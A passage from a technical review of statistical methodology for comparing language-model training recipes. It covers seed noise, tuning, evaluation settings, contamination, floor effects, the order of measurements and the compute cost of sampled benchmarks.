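The researchers then train both recipes twice more, with a shared seed each time, and the three gaps are 4.5, 1.0 and 3.2 points. The average is 2.9 and the standard deviation is 1.77. Dividing the standard deviation by √3 gives a standard error of 1.02, so the t statistic (the average divided by its standard error) is about 2.8. The standard deviation is very uncertain with only three runs, so t must exceed 4.3 (the value for two degrees of freedom) to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The 95 per cent confidence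 interval runs from −1.5 to 7.3 points. The second recipe may well be better, but the researchers can't conclude that from these runs. If a fourth run left the average and standard deviation unchanged, the result would just reach significance.

The first test compares two particular models and the second compares the recipes that produced them, so the results don't contradict each other and neither test can replace the other. All the runs use the same 1,319 problems, so the variation between seeds doesn't show how much the gap depends on the choice of problems. Wang also compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. More of these pairs differed significantly on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, than chance in the problems and answers would explain, while fewer did on HellaSwag.

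### How large is seed noise?

Seed noise in test loss is small compared with most differences between recipes, but not with the smallest ones that could matter. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times on 200 million tokens, changing both the initialisation and the data order. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 nats. Changing only the initialisation gave 0.0076, and changing only the data order gave 0.0072. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found standard deviations of about 0.01 nats or less for models with 80 million parameters, with and without experts. Training on the same text 32 times raised the figure to as much as 0.06 on one collection of books.

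With a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats, two runs of the same recipe differ in test loss by more than 0.023 nats about one time in twenty. Teoh's loss penalty of 0.030 nats for multi-token prediction is larger than this, and the loss was higher at all four model sizes. But models with very different success rates can differ in test loss by as little as 0.001 nats. Reducing the standard error of a loss comparison to 0.001 nats would take about 130 runs of each recipe. Unless larger models vary much less than these small ones, "equal test loss" can in practice only mean equal to within a couple of hundredths of a nat.

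*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, by Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), has the best measurements of how much benchmark scores vary between runs. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the initialisation. The last column of the table, calculated from their standard deviations, shows the gap that two runs of the same recipe would exceed one time in twenty.

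| Benchmark | Problems | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds | Gap exceeded 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 points | 4.9 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 | 0.3 |

The two sampled benchmarks are much noisier relative to their scores. The standard deviation on HumanEval is 15 per cent of the average score, compared with 0.2 per cent on HellaSwag. Smaller models may vary more. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that the seed alone can change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. A gain of about 2 points at this scale is therefore often seed noise.

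Fine-tuning adds its own seed noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run, changing only the seed, and the scores varied about twice as much as the usual error bar for a 1,000-question benchmark would suggest. Comparing pretraining recipes after fine-tuning therefore requires repeated runs of both pretraining and fine-tuning.

### Reducing seed noise

Using the same seeds for both recipes can remove much of the variation. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training first on an artificial bracket language improves a model. With three seeds, the ordinary recipe had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 per cent, and the new recipe improved them by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The t statistic for the gain is above 20, so three runs were enough. But on BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from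 −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either a gain or a loss.

The ordinary recipe's average differed by 0.5 points between seeds, more than the 0.3-point advantage that Yano and colleagues found in one setting for leaving out learning-rate decay. Pairing runs by seed might make a 0.3-point gap detectable, but only with repeated runs. Pairing may also help less when two recipes differ so much that sharing an initialisation and data order no longer makes their results similar.

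Researchers with only one run can estimate benchmark noise from its last checkpoints. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained twenty models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initialisations and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between the final checkpoints of a run also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for initialisation and 0.86 for data order. The variation between checkpoints therefore shows which benchmarks are noisy, but it may be smaller than the variation between runs, because neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training and a learning rate close to zero keeps them similar.

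Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints also helps. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two training corpora would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. Averaging raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9 to 71.3 per cent for a combined score on 30 benchmarks. They scored the benchmarks by reference-answer loss, so the gain may differ for pass rates.

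A simple formula shows which remedy is worth paying for. If researchers train each recipe R times and sample K answers from every model to each of n shared problems, the variance of the average gap is roughly

V_p/n + V_a/(n·K·R) + V_s/R

where V_p is the variance that comes from the choice of problems, V_a from the randomness of the answers and V_s from the seeds. Take GSM8K with pass rates around 30 per cent. By Wang's rule, V_p and V_a add up to about 0.21. Suppose V_p is a fifth of this and the seeds alone give the gap a standard deviation of 1 point.

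| Runs per recipe | Answers per problem | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 1 | 16 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Four runs with one answer per problem are better than one run with sixteen answers per problem, though they take far more compute. The last column applies when the researchers already know how large the seed noise is. If they have to estimate it from the same four runs, the gap has to be larger to count.

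### Incomplete tuning

Repeating a badly tuned training recipe measures its performance more precisely, but doesn't show how well it would perform if properly tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues showed how much tuning affects scaling laws. At each model size, they tried 4, 16, 64 or 256 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and weight decay) and kept the best. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. With 4 combinations, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were too noisy to fit one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but predicted the performance of larger models poorly, and only with 256 was it accurate.

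Small models are harder to tune because fewer hyperparameter combinations work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. With four random tries, the chance that none comes this close is 72 per cent for the smaller model and 27 per cent for the larger one. The small models then look worse than they should, so the fitted law overstates the benefit of scale. Even 0.1 bits per character is a wide margin. At an average of 4.5 characters per token, it is about 0.3 nats per token, ten times Teoh's penalty for multi-token prediction.

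An earlier paper, *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025), explains why the required number of tries depends so strongly on the model. Lourie, He and Cho trained 1,024 models in each of three settings and found that, near the best combination of hyperparameters, the loss is shaped like a bowl with seed noise added. Combinations with an excess loss below e lie within a distance proportional to √e of the best one. If g hyperparameters matter, these combinations fill a volume proportional to e^(g/2). The best of M random tries typically lands in the best 1/M of the volume, so its excess loss shrinks as M^(−2/g). Going from 4 to 256 tries divides the excess by 8 when g = 4 and by about 4,000 when g = 1, although seed noise limits the reduction. In the newer study, g fell to about one as models grew.

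A study that compares recipes should therefore spend most of its tuning on the small models. This is usually feasible, because one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million. Both recipes also need enough tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues compared two positions for the normalisation layers in a transformer and found that one (post-norm) was harder to tune. Even after trying about 500 hyperparameter combinations at each of the two smaller sizes, they thought its scaling law could improve with further search.

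That comparison also shows the danger of extrapolating. When the researchers fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, the laws predicted that post-norm would overtake its rival at sizes beyond those they had trained, but not when they fitted one irreducible loss for both. Laws fitted to different random sets of 128 runs agreed near the data but gave very different irreducible losses, so these experiments can't settle which design would do better at very large sizes.

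These results all concern loss, but tuning by a sampled benchmark creates another problem, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. If 16 combinations were equally good and HumanEval scores had the standard deviation that Madaan and colleagues measured, the best would score about 3 points above the average by luck alone. A recipe with more combinations would therefore have an unfair advantage. Retraining the chosen combination with new seeds and testing it on problems not used to choose it removes this bias.

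### Prompt format, answer extraction and temperature

A benchmark gap can be statistically significant even when the models solve problems equally well. Suppose two models each solve 30 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, but one puts its final answer where the checking program looks for it 95 per cent of the time and the other only 85 per cent. Their scores would be 28.5 and 25.5 per cent. More problems, answers and seeds would make this 3-point gap more certain without explaining it. Reading a sample of the failed answers would reveal the cause, as would reporting how often the program finds no answer.

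*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much evaluation details affect the scores of nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's score by up to 15 points. Changing top_p, which excludes unlikely tokens from sampling, moved it by up to 8 points, as did running the same model on different computer clusters. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions did worse without their usual prompt format, and a low limit on answer length cut off some solutions.

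The largest of these figures are extreme cases, and some come from AIME'24, which has only 30 problems. One model averaged 22.2 per cent over three runs with one evaluation program and 17.7 per cent with another. The difference is four correct answers out of 90, which could easily be chance. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

A scaling study can avoid most of these problems by testing all its models with the same program, prompts and hardware. Temperature is harder to standardize, because a training recipe can change how confident a model is. If one recipe produces flatter probabilities, a temperature of 1 may lower that model's score more than the other's, even if both would do equally well at their best temperatures. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise choosing the best temperature for each model. Researchers should make that choice on separate problems,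 because picking the highest score on the test itself would again let luck inflate the result.

Readers often can't check any of this, because only 29 of the 51 scaling papers that Li and colleagues surveyed described how they evaluated their models.

### Contamination

If benchmark problems appear in the training text, a model can score well by memorising the answers. Training every model on the same corpus doesn't make the comparison fair, because one recipe may memorise more than another. Contamination would probably favour mixture-of-experts models with many experts, since extra parameters help models store facts. Nakamura and colleagues were right to repeat their pretraining without GSM8K's training problems.

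A gain on an old test may not carry over to newer problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and LIMR, a version of it trained further by reinforcement learning. The extra training raised the score on AIME'24 from 20.7 to 30.7 per cent, but on AIME'25 the score fell from 8.7 to 7.8. They saw this pattern in several models and attribute it to overfitting. But the newer test was also harder for these models, which leaves less room for a gain to show, and each test has only 30 problems.

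Another remedy is to change the numbers in each problem before every evaluation, so that a memorised answer is wrong. *VarBench* (2024) did this five times for eight models, and the standard deviation of each model's score across versions was 0.4 to 1.1 points. Comparing models on the same version should cancel part of that variation. A model that remembers the method from a published solution would still have an advantage.

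### When small models solve almost nothing

Small models may score so low on a hard benchmark that it can't show any difference between recipes. This is called a floor effect. Allen-Zhu gave models the birth years of three people, followed by three statements of the form "B was born in the same year as A", and asked for the birth years of the three people in B's position. Models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens scored no better than guessing. An architecture that would make a larger model much better at such reasoning would show no advantage on this test at that scale.

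Scores at the floor can also look deceptively precise. The 80-million-parameter models in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* had almost the same accuracy with every seed because they were all close to guessing. A small spread between seeds is reassuring only if the benchmark can also distinguish good models from bad ones. Heineman and colleagues tested this by checking whether models with 150 million parameters ranked training corpora in the same order as models with 1 billion. On GSM8K accuracy, the two sizes agreed on 46 per cent of pairs of corpora, no better than chance.

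Reference-answer loss is less noisy and raised the agreement to 77 per cent. But this is agreement between reference-answer loss in small models and reference-answer loss in larger ones, so it doesn't show that the small models predict which corpus gives more correct answers.

Sometimes changing the question format is enough to reduce the noise in a benchmark. After 210 billion tokens, the models trained by Madaan and colleagues scored 25.9 per cent on MMLU when they had to choose a letter, where guessing gives 25. They scored 37.5 per cent when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers instead, and the standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.49 to 0.12 points. Scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.92 across 70 other models, so the full-answer format is a reasonable substitute early in training.

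When pass@1 on a sampled benchmark is too low for a useful comparison, researchers can use easier problems or report pass@k for a large k. A model with a very low pass@1 can still have a substantial pass@100. The ranking at k = 100 may differ from the ranking at k = 1, so a large k helps only if the study is about success after many attempts.

Allen-Zhu's solution is to train small models on artificial tasks that isolate one skill, such as following a chain of links through a list. These tasks showed clear differences between architectures, and Allen-Zhu reports that several of the same patterns appeared in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Those results are preliminary, and a recipe that does well on an artificial task still needs to be tested on real problems in a model large enough to solve some of them.

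## What should a scaling study measure before it draws a conclusion?

A study that compares training recipes should measure test loss, loss on separate kinds of text, reference-answer loss and pass rates, then fine-tune the models and measure the pass rates again. Generating the answers takes very little compute compared with training the models. It is harder to get models that can solve some of the problems, and to do enough training runs to tell a real difference from seed noise. Experiments support most of these measurements individually, but nobody has tested the whole procedure, so the order and the rules for stopping are a matter of judgement.

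### When to add a sampled benchmark

A study needs a sampled benchmark if it changes the architecture, the training objective, the optimizer or the regularisation (settings such as weight decay that keep the parameters small). In experiments, extra experts and multi-token prediction both changed pass rates in ways that test loss did not show. If only model size and training length change, Du and colleagues' results suggest that test loss is enough.

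Different training data are another well-supported reason to add a sampled benchmark. Even Lourie, Cho and colleagues, who recommend comparing models by loss, restrict their method to studies that keep the data fixed. Different tokenizers are a weaker reason. Bits per byte makes the losses comparable, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the tokenizer had little effect on the relation between losses, so a sampled benchmark is only a precaution in this case.

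If developers will train the model further, they need scores from after that training. Yano and colleagues found that models with similar pass rates before fine-tuning can score very differently afterward, so sampling beforehand can't replace those later scores.

The remaining two conditions don't depend on any particular experiment. If the gap in loss is within seed noise, test loss can't rank the recipes, so the study needs another measurement. If the conclusion is about writing code or solving mathematics, the researchers have to run code the models generate or check their answers. Test loss is enough for a study that concludes only that a recipe produces a model that predicts web text better.

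At least one of these conditions holds for nearly every comparison of recipes. Even then, sampling-based benchmarks add little if the models solve almost none of the problems.

### Models that are too weak

Many scaling studies use models that are too weak for GSM8K. *Hinted Scaling Laws* tested Delphi, a family of open models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters, and the models' GSM8K scores stayed at the noise floor until training compute reached 10^22 operations. That is about 80 times the compute needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. Training a small model for much longer doesn't necessarily help. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on an openly documented training run, lists a GSM8K score of 3.3 per cent for OLMo 2 1B after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining.

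The training data matter a great deal, though. Mathematics made up a quarter of the text in Nakamura and colleagues' usual runs, and one of their models scored 31.8 per cent after only 125 billion tokens. Researchers comparing recipes on mathematics at a small scale should therefore include plenty of mathematics in the corpus.

Researchers can also add mathematical data later in training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, describes an experiment in which a further 10 billion tokens of training, half from a mathematics collection, raised a model's GSM8K score by 38 points. But this compares models after mathematical training, and the recipe that does best then may not have done best before it.

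A third option is to give the model hints. *Hinted Scaling Laws* puts part of a worked solution in the prompt, either its opening or the whole solution with some words hidden. With half the words hidden, every Delphi model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored above 7 per cent. Another version of the method uses a stronger model's token preferences as the hint. With this version, a law fitted to the hinted and unhinted scores of models trained with at most 10^20 operations predicted the largest model's unhinted score, 25.9 per cent, to within 3 points. A law fitted to the unhinted scores alone predicted a score 13 points too low.

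One hinted attempt per problem also ranked models of nearly equal ability as accurately as five ordinary attempts. However, a hinted score partly measures how well a model finishes someone else's solution, and a training recipe could improve that skill without helping the model find the right approach itself. The forecasts compared models within a family, so they don't show whether hints rank different recipes correctly.

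### The order of measurement

| Step | Measurement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test loss, with several seeds and separate tuning for each recipe | Experiments on seed noise and tuning |
| 2 | Loss on each kind of text, such as web pages, code and mathematics | Mostly judgement |
| 3 | Reference-answer loss on the chosen benchmarks | Experiments, but few that compare recipes |
| 4 | pass@1 and pass@k with fixed prompts and sampling settings | Experiments |
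| 5 | Pass rates after fine-tuning every model on the same data | Experiments, mostly without repeated pretraining |

The early steps take little compute once the models are trained, and they work on models of any size. The later ones take more compute or need models that can solve some problems. Researchers shouldn't eliminate recipes step by step, because a recipe that does badly at step 1 may win at step 5. A reasonable rule is to drop a recipe on loss alone only if it is more than 0.127 nats behind, the deficit that one of Yano and colleagues' models made up in fine-tuning. That figure comes from one comparison, so it isn't an established limit on what fine-tuning can make up.

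Studies disagree about how to tune models. Li and colleagues recommend a fixed learning rate, or one set by a formula, because their fitted laws were less stable when they picked the best rate for each model. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that thorough tuning mattered more than anything else. The difference may come from how thoroughly each team searched. Li and colleagues tried learning rates about a factor of two apart, and suspect that some models ended up closer to their true best rate than others. Their advice also concerns fitting laws. When a study compares recipes instead, a single fixed rate favours whichever recipe it happens to suit, so each recipe should get its own search with the same number of tries.

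*GLM-5* reports that, with the original Muon optimizer, the attention design from DeepSeek-V3 scored 48.9 per cent on BBH, while a more conventional design scored 53.3. When the team changed Muon to update each attention head's weights separately, the DeepSeek design's score rose to 51.8. Researchers who tried only the original optimizer would have blamed the architecture for a gap that came largely from the optimizer.

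Step 2 takes almost no extra compute, since researchers already calculate the loss on every held-out token and only have to average it by source. Recommending it is a judgement, because none of the language-model studies that found a conflict between test loss and answers reports loss by source.

Before step 4, researchers should check that their benchmarks can separate the models. Heineman and colleagues divide the largest gap between any two models by the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, both relative to the average score. Suppose scores on one benchmark span 6 points and vary by 1.5 points between checkpoints, while scores on another span 3 points and vary by 0.3. If the average scores are similar, the ratios are 4 and 10, so the second benchmark is more useful despite its smaller spread. Across benchmarks, this ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often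 results from small models correctly predicted which training corpus would be better at 1 billion parameters. Neither the spread nor the noise alone was a good predictor of that accuracy. The test compared only training corpora, so using the ratio to choose benchmarks for comparing optimizers or architectures is an extrapolation.

The sampling settings should stay the same throughout, apart from a temperature chosen for each model on separate problems.

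### Three or more scales

A difference at one size may not hold at another, as the results for multi-token prediction and mixture-of-experts models show. Lourie, Cho and colleagues recommend testing a few well-separated sizes rather than many similar ones. They used three sizes, fitted their scaling laws to the two smaller ones, and checked the predictions on the largest.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) recommends using compute to train more model sizes, each with a different seed, rather than the same model with several seeds. This is sensible for fitting one law, because every run then adds information about both scale and noise. It works less well for deciding whether the gap between two recipes is growing. Suppose the gap on a benchmark is 0.5 points at the smallest size and 2.5 at the largest, and seed noise gives the gap from a single pair of runs a standard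 deviation of 1 point. With one pair at each size, the 2-point increase has a standard error of 1.4 points and could easily be chance. Four pairs at each size would reduce the standard error to 0.7, and the same increase would then probably be real.

Measuring pass rates at several model sizes takes much more compute than measuring loss at several sizes. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of model size, so adding models with 62 and 250 million parameters to a 1-billion-parameter run takes only 7 per cent more compute. Those models are useful for measuring loss, but they will solve almost nothing. If 1 billion parameters is the smallest useful size for pass rates, the other two models have to be larger, and training models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters takes 21 times as much compute as training the first alone. Many studies will have to settle for measuring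 loss at three sizes and pass rates at one or two, and limit their conclusions about pass rates to the sizes where they measured them.

### What each result allows

The conclusion depends on how test loss and the sampled benchmark compare.

| Test loss | Sampled benchmark | What one can conclude | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The recipes are about equally good at this size, on this benchmark | Fine-tune both and compare again |
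| Same | Different | The recipe affects answers in a way that test loss misses | Compare reference-answer loss and loss by kind of text |
| Different | Same | One recipe predicts text better, with no visible benefit for answers | Compare on a second benchmark and after fine-tuning |
| Different | Different, lower loss does better | One recipe is better by both measures | Compare at matched loss and at larger sizes |
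| Different | Different, higher loss does better | Test loss gives the wrong ranking for this task | Retune both recipes and repeat on a second benchmark |
| Any | Both near zero | Nothing about answers | Use easier problems, hints or larger models |

Researchers should call two recipes' scores different only if the gap is larger than the combined noise from seeds, problems and answers. A gap that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the scores are the same. If the 95 per cent confidence interval for a GSM8K gap runs from −2 to 3 points, one recipe could still be 3 points better. Researchers should decide in advance what gap is too small to matter, say 1 point, and call the scores the same only if the whole interval lies between −1 and 1 point. Many studies with one run per recipe won't be able to support either conclusion, and more seeds are then the only useful next step.

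A recipe with lower loss may also improve the benchmark score by more than the loss predicts. Suppose accuracy rises by 83 points for each nat the loss falls, as in the earlier example, and the new recipe lowers the loss by 0.02 nats. We would then expect accuracy to rise by about 1.7 points. If it actually rises by 5, the lower loss explains only about a third of the gain, and a study that reported loss alone would greatly underrate the recipe.

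Such a comparison requires several models from each recipe, with different losses. Checkpoints from the middle of a run are convenient but can mislead, because the learning rate hasn't finished decaying. Shorter runs that complete their own learning-rate schedules are better. Du and colleagues trained 28 small models this way.

A result in the fifth row is the most surprising, so it needs the most checking. Incomplete tuning, leaked benchmark problems or a difference in answer format could each produce it. If none of these explains it, the recipe is better for that task but not necessarily for others.

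### What the measurements cost

Training a model with N = 1 billion parameters on D = 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 operations by the rule C = 6ND. Li and colleagues found that using this rule instead of a detailed count had no visible effect on their fitted laws. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, or 2 × 10^9. Sampling 16 answers to each of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, at 300 tokens per answer, produces 6.3 million tokens and takes about 1.3 × 10^16 operations, which is 0.01 per cent of the training compute.

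| Task | Operations | Share of one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-answer loss on GSM8K | 8 × 10^14 | 0.0007% |
| GSM8K, 16 answers per problem | 1.3 × 10^16 | 0.01% |
| HumanEval, 200 answers per problem | 2.0 × 10^16 | 0.02% |
| Fine-tuning once on 395,000 solutions | 7.1 × 10^17 | 0.6% |
| Fine-tuning with four learning rates, three passes each | 8.5 × 10^18 | 7% |
| Pretraining with one more seed | 1.2 × 10^20 | 100% |

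The table assumes 300 tokens per answer, solution or scored problem, and excludes prompt tokens. A prompt with 1,000 tokens of worked examples would add about a fifth to the GSM8K figure if the software processes it once per problem and reuses it for all 16 answers.

Counting operations understates how long generation takes. To produce each token, the chip reads all the model's parameters from memory but does little arithmetic with them unless it is generating many answers at once. The Olmo 3 team trained its models at 41 to 43 per cent of the hardware's peak speed. Suppose training runs at 40 per cent of the peak and generation at 1 per cent. On a chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second, training would take 83 hours and generating the GSM8K answers would take 21 minutes. Even then, generation would take only 0.4 per cent as long as training.

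The figure can grow for models that write out long reasoning. Answers of 20,000 tokens would take at least 67 times as much compute as answers of 300. The Olmo 3 report mentions long answers as one reason evaluation took a larger share of compute after pretraining. When the team fine-tuned its 32-billion-parameter model, it trained with four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints.

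For most pretraining studies, sampling adds too little compute to justify leaving it out. Training two recipes with four seeds each takes 9.6 × 10^20 operations, and sampling GSM8K for all eight models adds about 10^17. Fine-tuning all eight with four learning rates adds 7 per cent. Most of the compute in a careful study goes to repeated pretraining.

### What checklists and laboratories measure

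Li and colleagues published a checklist of 24 questions for scaling-law papers, covering the formula, the training runs, the data taken from them and the fitting method. The checklist includes the evaluation metric and dataset, but not repeated seeds, prompts, temperature or the number of sampled answers. This omission is understandable because the checklist is meant to make fitted laws reproducible, and most of those laws predict loss. But researchers could answer all 24 questions without giving readers enough information to judge a 3-point gap on GSM8K.

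Researchers can also repeat the wrong part of a study. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) repeated its curve fitting with 30 random seeds but trained only one model for each combination of model size and token count, always with the same seed. The repeats measure how stable the fitting is, but not how much the losses would change if the team trained the models again.

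Olmo 3 comes closest to the full procedure. It used loss on reference answers, measured in bits per byte, to make decisions based on small models. To choose the proportions of different web topics, for example, it trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures and predicted which mixture would give the lowest average loss on the answers. The new mixture lowered that average by 0.056 bits per byte in models with 1 billion parameters, although loss rose slightly on 13 of the 54 tasks.

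For later decisions, once the models could solve some problems, they used mathematics and code benchmarks that required the models to generate answers. They also looked for noise in their benchmarks and reduced it by replacing 1,000-question samples with full test sets, drawing more answers for pass@k, and dropping BoolQ, where models tended to switch between answering mostly yes and mostly no. To choose data for mid-training, they tested the candidate models both before and after fine-tuning. They held out four benchmarks until the models were finished, to check that they hadn't tuned their choices to the others.

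The GLM-5 paper compares attention designs on four benchmarks, including GSM8K and HumanEval, as well as on loss. It also fine-tunes two versions of the model, one with full attention and one with sparse attention (which uses only some of the earlier tokens), and finds that they tie on both training loss and benchmarks. But the table of attention designs gives only one score per design, and the DeepSeek design's initial 5-point deficit on HumanEval is about eight problems, so chance could explain it.

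*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) shows why it helps to report different kinds of benchmark separately. It compares Olmo 3 with a model of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, that replaces some attention layers with recurrent ones. The new model scored higher on every average, but by very different amounts: 3.8 points on multiple-choice science questions, 1.5 on code and 0.5 on mathematics. Olmo 3's averages differ by up to 0.2 points between the two reports, and that doesn't include variation between training seeds. The result is therefore decent evidence of a gain on science questions but very weak evidence of a gain on mathematics.

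A study that reports pass rates should therefore add several items to Li and colleagues' checklist:

- the number of training seeds, and whether the recipes shared them
- the number of settings tried for each recipe at each size
- the prompts, temperature, answer length limit and number of answers per problem
- the program that checked the answers, and how often it found no answer to check
- the fine-tuning data and the learning rates tried
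- the result for every problem, so that other researchers can make paired comparisons
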